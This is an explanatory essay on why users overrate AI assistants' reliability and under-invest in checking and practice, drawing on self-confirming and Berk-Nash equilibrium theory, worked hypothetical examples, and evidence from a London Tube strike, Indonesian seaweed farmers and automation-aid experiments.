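# Overrating an AI tool's reliability: under-investment in checking and skill, and whether AI-free tasks correct it

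## What users can be wrong about, and what it costs them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude get some things wrong. How often depends on the model and the task, and users mostly have to guess. Overconfidence in AI outputs means believing that the AI is right more often than it is. People who believe this tend to check too little, so they miss errors, and they may also stop practising skills they will need when the assistant fails. One remedy is to make people do part of their work without AI. It is unclear whether this corrects the belief, partly because a person who "overrates the tool" could be making any of several mistakes.

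Cal Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior software engineer in Silicon Valley, once sceptical about AI, who took up the programming agent Claude Code and soon let it write all his code. He guessed that a task that used to take him a week now took two days. He knew he should review the code, but code that somebody else wrote is hard to understand and everyone around him was trying to go faster, so it was "easy to just blow it off". Then features he had generated this way crashed his company's product twice, and his boss told him he would lose his job if it happened again. He now programs largely by hand and uses AI only for small tasks such as tests and throw-away scripts.

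### Four beliefs about one tool

Skipping the reviews made sense only if the AI's code was nearly always sound. No single number can describe how often an AI is right, because its accuracy varies widely with the kind of question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on nine sets of questions. It got 98.3% right on a set of short factual questions and 19.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Someone who has used the model only to look up facts will badly overrate it on very hard academic questions.

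Users can also misjudge their unaided skill, meaning how good they are without the AI. Koch (2026) explains in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI makes this skill hard to judge because a novice's essay can now read like an expert's. People who judge their skill by what they produce with AI will then overrate it.

Users can also be wrong about how much time and effort the tool saves. The engineer's "two days" was a guess, and it left out the hours that he and his colleagues later spent on two crashes. He may not be unusual. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers released more software with AI but worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code went live. A user can know exactly how often the AI errs and still overestimate the time saved by forgetting to count the repairs.

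The last thing users can be wrong about is how using the AI will affect their later skill. This is a forecast, so a person can judge their current skill correctly and still get it wrong. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of the research, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) find that some people do worse once the assistant is gone, while others have learned from it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

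These beliefs are related to some extent. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trial of an AI system for literature reviews in which 22 of 63 participants were willing to accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Participants who expected to save more time tended to be more willing, with a correlation of 0.30, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Perhaps people who trust a tool expect to save time because they don't plan to check, or perhaps people who badly want to save time persuade themselves to trust it. Either way the link is weak, and a physician who is anxious about losing her skills may still overrate the AI's diagnoses.

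### Knowing the average without spotting the errors

A belief is calibrated when its stated probability matches how often the thing happens. In Koch's illustration, someone who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements should be right on about 70% of them. One could ask more of a user than calibration.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 90 are right. Ruth gives each answer a 90% chance of being right, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she has no idea which ten are wrong. Tom knows the subject better and sorts the answers into 80 that look sound, of which 79 are right, and 20 that look doubtful, of which 11 are right. He gives each answer in the first group a 99% chance of being right and each answer in the second 55%, so he is calibrated too. Suppose also that each of them has time to check 20 answers and that a check always exposes an error. Ruth can only pick at random,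 so on average she finds two of the ten errors. Tom checks the 20 doubtful answers and finds nine.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "discrimination" for what Tom has and Ruth lacks. Its example is a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to each of its own answers and is right 60% of the time. That model has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Researchers can measure discrimination in users by how often users accept the AI's correct answers and how often they accept its incorrect ones, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) does. Ruth's rates are both 100% if she accepts everything, while Tom's are 88% and 10% if he accepts only the sound pile.

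Users can both overestimate an AI's accuracy and struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared users' confidence in an AI's answers with the model's internal confidence, which users normally never see. They called the difference between the two the calibration gap, and the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. Users overestimated the accuracy of the models tested, which have since been superseded. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

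So far, AI assistants can flag their own mistakes only in part, so users still have to do much of the checking themselves. Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its questions wrong and separates its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the average published method. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With separation at the top of the published range, it would still have to withhold about 28%. Xu and colleagues met the same limit when they tried to use GPT-5-mini's confidence to decide which questions to pass to a human, because its confidence was distributed similarly across correct and incorrect answers.

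### Checking and practice

Users can put effort into checking and into practice. Checking means finding out whether a particular output is right, for example by reading the code or looking up the source, and it helps immediately with that output. Practice means doing the task oneself often enough to become or stay good at it. Its benefits come later, when the AI is unavailable, and whenever the user needs to know the subject well enough to notice an error.

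Careful checking does not replace practice. One commenter on Newport's post, an engineering manager who had gone back to programming, had Claude fix a nasty bug and then spent several days reviewing the fix. It passed a strict review by colleagues, but a week later the commenter could barely explain it to a manager.

Spending little time on checking or practice can be sensible. Suppose a check takes five minutes and an error that slips through wastes two hours. Checking every answer then saves time overall if more than about one answer in 24 is wrong. If the AI errs once in 100 answers, a user who never checks is right not to. If it errs once in ten, each skipped check saves five minutes but loses twelve on average, so a user who skips checks because they believe the rate is one in 100 is making a mistake. This mistake is called under-investment, which means spending less time on checking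 or practice than the facts justify. An observer who sees both users skip their checks but doesn't know the error rate can't tell which one is under-investing.

It is therefore risky to infer how reliable users think an AI is from how often they check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes a lot of effort, and they might do so even if they knew its exact error rate. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that everyday chatbot users check routinely, largely regardless of how much they trust the answers. Over-reliance is also defined by behaviour, as accepting wrong AI output or using AI where working without it would be better. Even a well-informed user will sometimes accept wrong output, since someone who doesn't check a 99%-reliable tool will accept about one error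 in every 100 answers.

Some checks also help very little. Across eight of the question sets that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini was wrong and the human participants, who were recruited online, were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The model was wrong on roughly 31%, so trusting their own answers would not have helped the participants on most of the questions it got wrong. An expert, or someone with time to look things up, might do much better.

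Much the same is true of practice. Riva and colleagues point out that people have always handed mental work to outside aids, often with good results. They suggest keeping the skills that matter most and whose loss would do the most harm if the system failed. Another commenter on Newport's post has built several products with Claude Code, has a rival company's model review the code, and reports that everything is running fine. If that holds up, the commenter has lost little by not coding by hand. Letting a skill lapse is a mistake when the person will need it and doesn't realise they are losing it, or when they relied on it to catch the AI's errors. Newport's engineer came to think he was in that position, and concluded that writing the code himself was "the only way to properly understand it".

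### What an AI-free task could teach

An AI-free task is one that a person must do without AI, whether by rule, by experiment or because the tool is unavailable. Examples include a closed-book exam and work that must be finished while the service is down. The engineer's return to hand-written code doesn't quite qualify, because he chose it, having already learned that something was wrong.

He learned it from the crashes, which are a form of outcome feedback, meaning that a source other than the AI shows the user whether an answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, call it ground-truth feedback and warn that in many domains people may not get it. A crashed product is hard to miss, but a user may never discover a wrong figure in a briefing note or bad advice about a quarrel with a friend, and then their opinion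 of the assistant doesn't change. Economists call a wrong belief self-confirming when it survives because the holder's own actions never produce evidence against it. They call a belief mis-specified when the possibilities the holder considers don't include the truth, and more data of the same kind may not correct it.

Of the four beliefs, an AI-free task can help correct those about time savings and the user's own skill, but it doesn't directly test the one about the AI's reliability. If the engineer's firm had made him write one feature a month by hand from the start, he would have learned how long a feature takes without Claude, which is one of the two numbers he needed to work out his time savings. He would also have learned whether he could still do the job and, after half a year, whether it was getting harder. But he would have learned nothing directly about the bugs in the features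 Claude had written in the meantime. For that, somebody would have had to test Claude's code, or have Claude write the same feature and compare the two versions.

Working without the assistant could affect his estimate of its reliability indirectly. A month of practice might help him notice more errors when he went back to reviewing. A hard day without Claude might also make him overrate it further, though he would have no new evidence about its errors.

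Users may also trust an AI tool too little. Jones and colleagues review research on computer advice from before chatbots, which found that people trusted it too little in some settings and too much in others. Koch cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have taken. Models in late 2026 are far more accurate than they were two or three years earlier, although Yona and colleagues note that even leading ones still make confident errors on plain factual questions when they have no search engine or other outside tool. Anyone who formed an opinion of chatbots in 2023 and never revised it probably underrates them now. Newport's engineer may have underrated the tools as a sceptic and then overrated them as a convert.

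Researchers therefore have to measure whether users overrate or underrate an AI. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), two groups who had received AI recommendations estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% and 67% on average, and individual estimates missed the true rate by about 14 to 18 percentage points. Someone who estimates 68% is overrating the AI if it is right 55% of the time, but underrating it if it is right 85% of the time.

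## How a wrong belief survives experience

Someone who uses an AI assistant every day and sees hundreds of its answers may still misjudge how often it is wrong if their belief about its reliability is self-confirming or mis-specified.

A made-up example can show both. Anna runs a small insurance brokerage and answers customers' questions with an AI assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each wrong answer she sends costs her £100 on average, because some of the customers who get one take their business elsewhere. Checking an answer takes £8 worth of her time and catches 80% of errors. If she sends answers unchecked, she later learns of 25% of the errors, usually from an annoyed customer. This percentage is the surfacing rate, the share of unchecked AI errors that the user later learns of. The other customers put up with the mistake or leave without complaining. Because customers leave for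 many reasons, Anna doesn't connect their leaving with the assistant.

Anna should check every answer. A check has a 16% chance of catching an error (20% × 80%), so it saves her £16 on average and costs £8. If the assistant were wrong 10% of the time, checking would break even.

### Evidence that never arrives

Suppose nobody ever complains, so Anna learns of an error only if she finds it herself. She has read good things about the assistant and believes it is right 95% of the time. She therefore estimates that a check is worth £4 (5% × 80% × £100), so she doesn't check. She then finds no errors, as she would expect when she isn't looking, and has no reason to change her mind.

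Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined it this way: each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game, so no player sees anything that contradicts them. But players may be quite wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently, because they never do. The idea also applies to one person using a tool. Anna correctly predicts what happens when she doesn't check, but she is wrong about what a check would find.

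Fudenberg and Levine (2009) called such beliefs about untried actions "superstitions" in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. People may never leave a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless they experiment enough with the actions they have been avoiding.

Anna could also end up in this position after some sensible testing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how well a product will sell at different prices. He compared the seller's problem to a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player doesn't know. Pulling one lever teaches the player nothing about the other. Trying the lever that looks worse will probably lose money today, but that lever might turn out to be better. A player who weighs this perfectly will try both for a while, and at some point will judge that one more try of the worse-looking lever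 isn't worth the cost. The player then gets no more evidence about that lever, so their opinion of it can't change, and there is some chance that it was the better one.

This can happen even when the seller has far more freedom and far less to learn. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts that McLennan found the same result for a seller who can charge any price in a range and knows that demand takes one of just two forms. These sellers follow the policy that does best on average across every form of demand they thought possible, but some still never learn which form is true.

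Anna may stop checking. Suppose she starts out unsure, and ten clean checks in a row would convince her that errors are too rare to be worth looking for. Each check has an 84% chance of finding nothing, so the chance of ten clean checks is about 17%. About one in six people in Anna's position would stop checking at that point and, if nobody complained, would never find out they were wrong.

If her first few checks instead happened to turn up unusually many errors, she would keep checking, and the later checks would correct her estimate of the error rate. So among people who keep using an assistant, overrating it should last longer than underrating it. Someone who stopped using it altogether after a bad start would also keep underrating it, since they would see none of its later answers.

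How serious this problem is depends on patience. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of research on the slot-machine problem, notes that the result holds only for players who value later winnings less than today's. Kelly proved in 1981 that a standard rule for choosing between the levers leads to complete learning for players who value both equally. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* likewise describes a modified pricing rule under which the seller always learns the true demand. So if missing evidence is the only problem, a person who keeps giving up some immediate gain to run an occasional test will eventually learn the truth.

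### Evidence that fits a wrong picture

The example now includes customer complaints again. Of 100 unchecked answers, 20 are wrong, and Anna receives complaints about five of them. How she interprets those complaints depends on what she believes about the errors she doesn't hear about.

If she knows that a quarter of errors surface, she can multiply by four, get the true error rate of 20%, and start checking. If she doesn't know the surfacing rate, five complaints are equally consistent with an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time with every error surfacing, 10% of the time with half surfacing, or 20% of the time with a quarter surfacing. She might settle on 5%. That belief would again be self-confirming, even though she considers the true rate possible, because nothing she sees distinguishes between the two.

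Anna may instead read the complaints in a simpler and perhaps more common way, counting every answer that draws no complaint as correct. Her belief is then mis-specified, because she never considers that an error could go unnoticed.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out where people with such beliefs end up. (Berk was a statistician who studied learning from wrong models.) A Berk-Nash equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

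- The person's action is the best one given their belief.
- Their belief is the one that best fits the data their action produces, out of all the beliefs they consider possible.

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the second condition would be that the belief is correct, but here it only has to be the best of the possibilities a person considers, all of which may be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people's behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind. They also show that when the truth is among the possibilities considered, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming one, so their concept also covers the earlier case. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux have since used it to study what people believe about AI.

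Fit is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is roughly the average gap between how probable each outcome really is and how probable it would be under one of the possibilities the person considers. The gap for each outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The average weights each outcome by how often it really occurs and each action by how often the person takes it. The possibility with the smallest average gap fits best, and someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, will eventually put all their confidence in it.

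Anna assumes that every error surfaces, so an error rate of 5% best fits her record of five complaints in 100 answers. Under that assumption, the record is about 12,000 times as probable at a 5% error rate as at a 20% rate. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore moves her away from the truth, and she becomes surer the more she uses the assistant without checking it.

A person can go wrong like this even when they see everything. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises them, and watches them perform again. The two performances are unrelated, so a poor one tends to be followed by a better one and a good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor says. The instructor overlooks this, attributes the change to the feedback, and concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.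 Seeing more students would only strengthen this belief.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) notes that most work in this field takes it as given that people hold a picture that leaves out the truth, and studies what follows from it. Esponda and Pouzo mention some explanations from other research for why people hold such a picture, including rules of thumb and the effort that attention takes. Both seem plausible for Anna, because complaints come to her but she would have to look for the errors that nobody reported.

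The example depends on Anna not noticing where her money goes. Unchecked errors cost her £20 per answer on average, and the complaints account for only £5 of that. Esponda and Pouzo assume in their main framework that people see their own payoffs, and they cover the other case in an appendix. If Anna could trace her losses to the assistant, she would see that they were four times as large as the complaints could explain. A user may never trace a loss to the assistant if it falls on someone else or shows up months later as a slightly worse year.

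### Two states that both last

Suppose Anna checks everything instead. She catches 16 of the 20 wrong answers in every 100, and a customer complains about one of the four she misses, so she knows of 17 errors. Because she still assumes an answer is right unless she learns otherwise, she concludes that the assistant is right 83% of the time.

| | Anna checks nothing | Anna checks everything |
|---|---|---|
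| Errors she sees per 100 answers | 5 | 17 |
| Accuracy she infers | 95% | 83% |
| What she thinks a check is worth | £4 | £13.60 |
| What a check is really worth | £16 | £16 |
| What a check costs | £8 | £8 |
| What she does next | carries on not checking | carries on checking |

Both columns are Berk-Nash equilibria. In each, Anna does what is best given her belief, and her belief is the best fit to what she sees. The assistant, the costs and Anna's way of reasoning are the same in both. Only her habits differ, and each habit produces the evidence that supports it.

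Small changes in how often she checks don't move her out of either state. If she normally checks nothing but starts checking one answer in ten out of curiosity, she sees about six errors per 100 answers overall. A check looks worth about £5, still less than it costs, so she stops checking. If she normally checks everything but skips one answer in ten, she sees about 16 errors per 100, and checking still looks well worth it. The tipping point is at about 42% of answers checked, where she sees errors in exactly 10% of her answers. Below that point her estimate drifts down and she checks less, and above it she checks more.

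Occasional tests would therefore correct the beliefs of a user who only lacks evidence, but they might not correct Anna's. A user who is unsure how many errors surface can learn the true error rate from a few checks a week, given enough weeks, because the share of checked answers that turn out wrong doesn't depend on complaints. Anna combines her few checked answers with the many that drew no complaint, which she counts as correct. Esponda and Pouzo write more generally that when a person's model is wrong, their beliefs can stay wrong and depend on their own actions "even if there is persistent experimentation".

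The Anna who checks still overestimates the assistant's accuracy at 83%, when it is 80%, but the error does her no harm because she acts as a fully informed person would. Esponda and Pouzo describe a similar case, in which a taxpayer wrongly believes that everyone pays the same rate on each extra pound. She happens to be right about the rate at her own income, so she works as much as she should.

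Her records also contain a clue that something is off. If 17% of answers were wrong, her checks would miss about 3.4 errors in every 100 answers, and she would hear about all of them if every error surfaced. She hears about one, so an attentive person might wonder whether other errors went unreported. The Anna who doesn't check has no such clue, because her five complaints match her belief exactly.

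Checking at the wrong times can also mislead. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes a person who decides each period how much income to invest. Her circumstances lead her to invest more when returns are low, but she doesn't realise the two are connected. As a result, she underestimates returns and invests too little. Anna could make a similar mistake if she checked answers only on quiet days and the questions on those days were easier.

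Wrong beliefs don't always settle like this. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. He would sell 34 units at the low price and two at the high one, so he should always charge 2. But he considers only a narrow range of demand curves, none of which fits both facts. When he charges 2, the curve that best fits his sales predicts that he would sell ten units at the high price, so raising the price looks more profitable. When he charges 10, the best-fitting curve makes the low price look more profitable. He never settles on one price, though in equilibrium he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36.

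Whether a seller gets stuck can depend on the direction of their error. In a related pricing problem, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows that a monopolist who overestimates how strongly customers react to price eventually settles on one price permanently. One who underestimates it may find that sales at each price are evidence against charging that price. Anna is like the monopolist who overestimates. Because she doesn't check, she misses the errors that would make checking look worthwhile, so she continues not to check.

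### Blaming something else

Anna goes wrong because she misreads silence. People can also see a failure clearly and blame the wrong thing for it.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study someone who overestimates their own ability, has no doubt about that estimate, and is trying to learn about something else that affects their results. In the paper's leading example, a team member expects great results, gets ordinary ones, and concludes that his teammates are worse than he thought. He takes over more of their work, the team does even worse, and he blames them for that too.

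The teammate could also be an AI assistant. Suppose Ben uses one to write reports, and a report's quality is his ability plus the assistant's, minus half the gap between the assistant's actual ability and the ability his way of working assumes. Both abilities are 50, but Ben is sure that his is 60. He starts with the right opinion of the assistant and uses it correctly, so his reports score 100, but he expected 110. Because he doesn't doubt his own ability, he lowers his rating of the assistant and relies on it less. The reports get worse, so he lowers his rating again. He ends up rating the assistant at 30 and producing reports that score 90. That is what he expects when he rates himself at 60 and the assistant at 30, so he stops revising his opinion.

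If Ben couldn't have changed how he used the assistant, he would have lowered his rating of it only to about 43, and his reports would still be worth 100. Being free to act on what he learned made both his beliefs and his work worse. Heidhues and colleagues also prove that the more it matters to get the action right, the further someone like Ben ends up from the truth. If the penalty is 0.8 points instead of half a point, Ben decides that the assistant is worth nothing, and his reports fall to 60. Too little confidence does much less damage. If Ben had rated himself at 40, he would have overrated the assistant slightly, at about 57, and lost around three points. His slightly disappointing results would then have kept his opinion of the assistant from rising further.

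Ben underrates his tool, as did the overconfident people in the experiment Koch cites. But Heidhues and colleagues point out that people can also refuse to give up an overly optimistic belief about a technology, not only a belief about themselves. Someone who is sure an assistant is excellent will blame disappointing results on something else, perhaps their own instructions or a colleague who supplied bad data. They can then see plenty of failures without thinking any less of the assistant.

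The theory assumes that this person never revises the favourite belief. Heidhues and colleagues defend the assumption with psychological research showing that people are reluctant to think less of themselves. It is less clear that people are as stubborn about software, though some who have staked their reputation or a large budget on it may be.

Castillo and Youn (2023), in *When Biased Beliefs Lead to Optimal Action*, tested the further implication that such a bias does harm only when a decision requires telling the two contributors apart. About 500 people at Texas A&M University took part. In one experiment, each did a simple on-screen slider task that set their productivity for the rest of the session. They then spent 50 rounds dividing 100 imaginary projects. Some divided them between themselves and a teammate, so they needed to know which of the two was better. Others divided them between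 the pair and a robot, so they needed to know only how good the pair was on average. Everyone saw the total output, with some random noise, but never who had contributed what.

In the last ten rounds, participants who had to compare themselves with a teammate lost 5.3% of the distance between the worst and best possible output, compared with 3.3% for those who needed only the average. Castillo and Youn then removed self-regard as a factor by having people judge two strangers, with a hint about one of them that was wrong a quarter of the time. The corresponding losses were 6.9% for people who had to tell the strangers apart and 3.9% for those who didn't. In the last ten rounds, a wrong hint still increased losses by about 5.5 percentage points in the first group but had no detectable effect in the second.

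This is decent evidence that it matters what a decision depends on, but the evidence that people end up with the beliefs the theory predicts is weaker. If participants had reached a stable belief, output would on average have matched their expectations, but after 50 rounds the gap between the two had shrunk by only 10–20%. Castillo and Youn couldn't tell whether people needed more time or just put up with being surprised. Participants' losses also fell over the rounds, whereas Ben's grew. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Goette and Kozakiewicz (2022) present their laboratory experiment as the first evidence of people being led astray in the way Heidhues and colleagues describe. However, Castillo and Youn describe the findings so far as mixed on whether people reach a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theory probably predicts the direction in which beliefs go wrong better than it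 predicts exactly where they stop.

Users of AI face both kinds of decision. If Ben is choosing between writing reports with his assistant and sending them to an outside firm, he needs to know only how good he and the assistant are together, and he can get that right even if he misjudges his own ability and the assistant's. But to decide whether to check the assistant's work, he needs to know how often the assistant itself is wrong.

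### Forced checking and AI-free tasks

If a regulator makes the Anna who checks nothing check every answer for a few months, she sees 17 errors per 100 answers instead of five. As she checks more answers, her estimate of the error rate rises from 5% towards 17%. Once it passes 10%, she thinks a check is worth more than £8. If the regulator drops the rule after that point, she keeps checking, keeps seeing 17 errors per 100, and stays in the other state. She goes back to checking nothing if the rule ends sooner, so it has to force enough checks to push her estimate past 10%.

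Anna might learn more than this if she compares her records from before and after the rule came in. The assistant didn't get worse that day, so she may conclude that it was making these errors last year too and nobody told her. That would correct her picture of how errors get reported as well as her estimate, and she could then work out the true rate of 20%.

The same process can run in reverse. If the Anna who checks everything gets too busy to check for several months, she notices only five errors per 100 answers. Her estimate of the error rate falls, and she probably thinks the assistant has improved. When work slows down, checking may no longer seem worth the trouble.

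Now suppose that the regulator makes Anna work without the assistant for a month instead. Like the engineer with his hand-written features, she learns about her own speed and skill, but the assistant produces no answers for her to check or for customers to complain about. What she sees while working alone is equally likely whether the assistant errs 5% or 20% of the time, so it gives her no reason to change her estimate. When the assistant comes back, she still believes that it is right 95% of the time and values a check at £4, so she still doesn't check.

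The month could lead her to start checking even if it didn't change her belief. If practice made her so good at spotting mistakes that she caught every one, a check would look worth £5 to her, still less than the £8 it costs. But if practice made her faster, so that a check cost £3, checking would be worth it even by her mistaken estimate. She would then start checking and see how many errors she had been missing.

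## When forced experience corrects a wrong belief: evidence from outside AI

Anna's month without her assistant did not change her opinion of it. But people who have to break a routine for a few days sometimes discover that they were wrong about the routine. Whether they do seems to depend on what the interruption lets them see.

### Commuters during a strike

On the evening of 4 February 2014, London Underground staff began a 48-hour strike that closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Many commuters had to find another way to work. Every station was open again by Friday morning, but *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) found that some of these commuters did not go back to their usual routes.

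The evidence comes from Oyster cards, which passengers touch on a reader as they enter and leave a station. The 2015 working paper by Larcom, Rauch and Willems, which has the same title, covers 18,113 people who took the Underground on every ordinary weekday morning for four weeks and on at least one strike day. The published version used data on nearly 100,000 commuters, according to Ormerod's newspaper column *Mind the gap*, and it reached the same main conclusions.

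Some people change their route in any given fortnight, even without a strike, so the researchers compared commuters whom the strike had affected with commuters who could travel as normal. They studied 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after normal service returned, the share travelling differently was between 1.2 and 5.4 percentage points higher among affected commuters, depending on who counts as affected.

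Larcom and colleagues favour the top of that range, which counts everyone who changed their usual journey during the strike. But commuters had some choice about this, and those already thinking of changing route may have been more likely to do so. Counting only people whose usual entry or exit station closed avoids this problem and gives 2.6 points. That figure is probably too low, because it treats people as unaffected if the strike closed only the station where they change trains. A fair guess is that between one in 40 and one in 20 affected commuters found a route they preferred. The rest got delays, which averaged four and a half minutes each way.

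The Underground map may explain why these people hadn't found the better route before. It shows the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them, more in some parts of London than in others. Larcom and colleagues measured the distortion around each station by comparing the true and mapped distances to every other station within two kilometres. Affected commuters in badly distorted areas were generally less likely to return to their old route, although the link disappears under some definitions of "affected". People on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, but that evidence is weaker.

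Larcom and colleagues tested whether these commuters had simply judged that a better route wasn't worth looking for. They used a standard rule from search theory, which recommends trying a new option whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of trying it. Affected commuters cut their journeys by about 20 seconds each way on average, counting those who found nothing better. The researchers valued this saving of 40 seconds a day at about £380 over four years. If commuters had been following the rule, trying the most promising new route for a single day would have had to cost them more than £380 in inconvenience.

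The £380 estimate is generous, because forty seconds a day for four years comes to less than 12 hours, which values travel time at more than £30 an hour. Even at £10 an hour, the trial would have been worth about £100, and few people would need to be paid that much to try a different train. The calculation also assumes that commuters knew how much they stood to gain. If they thought the other routes were worse, they had no reason to try them, and their belief was self-confirming, like that of Rothschild's seller who stops testing a price. Larcom and colleagues suggest that commuters may have been too pessimistic about the alternatives.

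Four things about the strike probably made it good at correcting such a belief:

- Commuters actually tried the alternative. With their station shut, many had little choice.
- They could see the result. Anyone with a watch knew how long the new journey took.
- They could compare it with their usual choice, because they had made the usual journey many times and could make it again on Friday. One commuter from Sydenham to Canary Wharf found a new starting station during the strike, alternated between the old and new routes for a while, and then settled on the new one.
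- They paid attention to the feature that mattered. People on their way to work tend to notice when they arrive.

The strike can't show that all four are necessary, since all four were present. Studies in which one was missing are more useful for that.

### Farmers who overlooked pod size

Seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida in Indonesia cut strands from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie them to lines, and harvest about five weeks later. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% couldn't say how big their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess what size would be best.

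Hanna and colleagues ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers and found that pod size mattered a good deal. In one version, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual, and fieldworkers helped them sort the pods into small, medium and large and tie each group to separate lines. In the other, 52 farmers planted pods of set weights, covering a wider range, at two spacings. The researchers estimated that the typical farmer in the first version could earn 7% more by sticking to the best of the sizes he already used. The estimate for the second version was 38%. These are projections from the trial harvests at past prices, and nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. The farmers did keep track of spacing, and most were already using the distance that worked best.

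The farmers watched the trials and helped with the planting and weighing. When the researchers came back, the participants had not changed their methods detectably more than a comparison group had. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot, broken down by pod size, and talked him through it. Two months later, participants were about 16 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report having changed a technique, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier (the average at the start was 106 grams). The evidence on pod size is rather weak, because chance alone would produce a difference that big between 5% and 15% of the time, depending on the analysis.

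Between the two visits, the farmers got a clearer view of the data they already had about their seaweed, but no new data. They had met the first condition for years without meaning to, because a single farmer's pods differed by about 39 grams from smallest to largest, so every harvest contained evidence about the effect of pod size. But they believed that size made no difference, so they didn't keep track of it and never saw that it did. Their situation differs from that of Fudenberg and Levine's players, who hold on to wrong beliefs because they lack evidence.

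The result has other possible explanations. The table named a best size, so farmers may have been following advice rather than learning. Hanna and colleagues think this unlikely, because only about 10% of farmers had said they would change their methods if a government or charity recommended it, compared with about 40% who would do so after seeing results from other plots. The farmers also knew that a summary was coming and may have waited for it, although they had time to plant in between. In the second version of the trial, pods of different weights were scattered at random along the lines, so a farmer would have needed an exceptional memory to learn anything from watching. That explanation doesn't apply to the 65 farmers whose pods hung on separate lines by size. They didn't respond to the trial alone either, and after the summary they made the clearest change, adding about 11 grams.

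Hanna and colleagues suggest some possible reasons why farmers noticed spacing and missed size. One is that a farmer can still see the spacing at harvest, but the pods have grown by then, so he would have to remember their original size for five weeks to connect it with the yield. Another is that experience with one technology teaches people what to watch for, and the lesson may be wrong for the next one. Farmers in northern India who had replaced their bullocks with tractors put blankets over the engines in cold weather, protection that bullocks need, and neglected to clean the air filters, a task bullocks had never required.

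### Operators who saw the aid fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied people who, unlike the commuters and farmers, were judging a machine's advice. Engineering students ran a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, and the analysis covered 23 of them. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by clicking to reveal the system's readings, and they had already spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand.

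The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it failed to signal two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter's feedback made them aware of this. For the other half, it worked perfectly. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly but failed to signal the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The students who had experienced failures had also been looking at the readings more often when nothing seemed wrong, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

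The students who had only heard the warning caught up quickly. When the aid stayed silent again three faults later, 22% of them missed the fault, compared with 18% of the others. Experiencing one real failure seems to have helped them where the warning hadn't. This fits a later finding in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) that an aid's failures affect people's behaviour more strongly than its successes do.

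However, the students learned only about the kind of failure they had met. On the last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had been looking at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper used false diagnoses in training instead. Bahner and colleagues report that those participants then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

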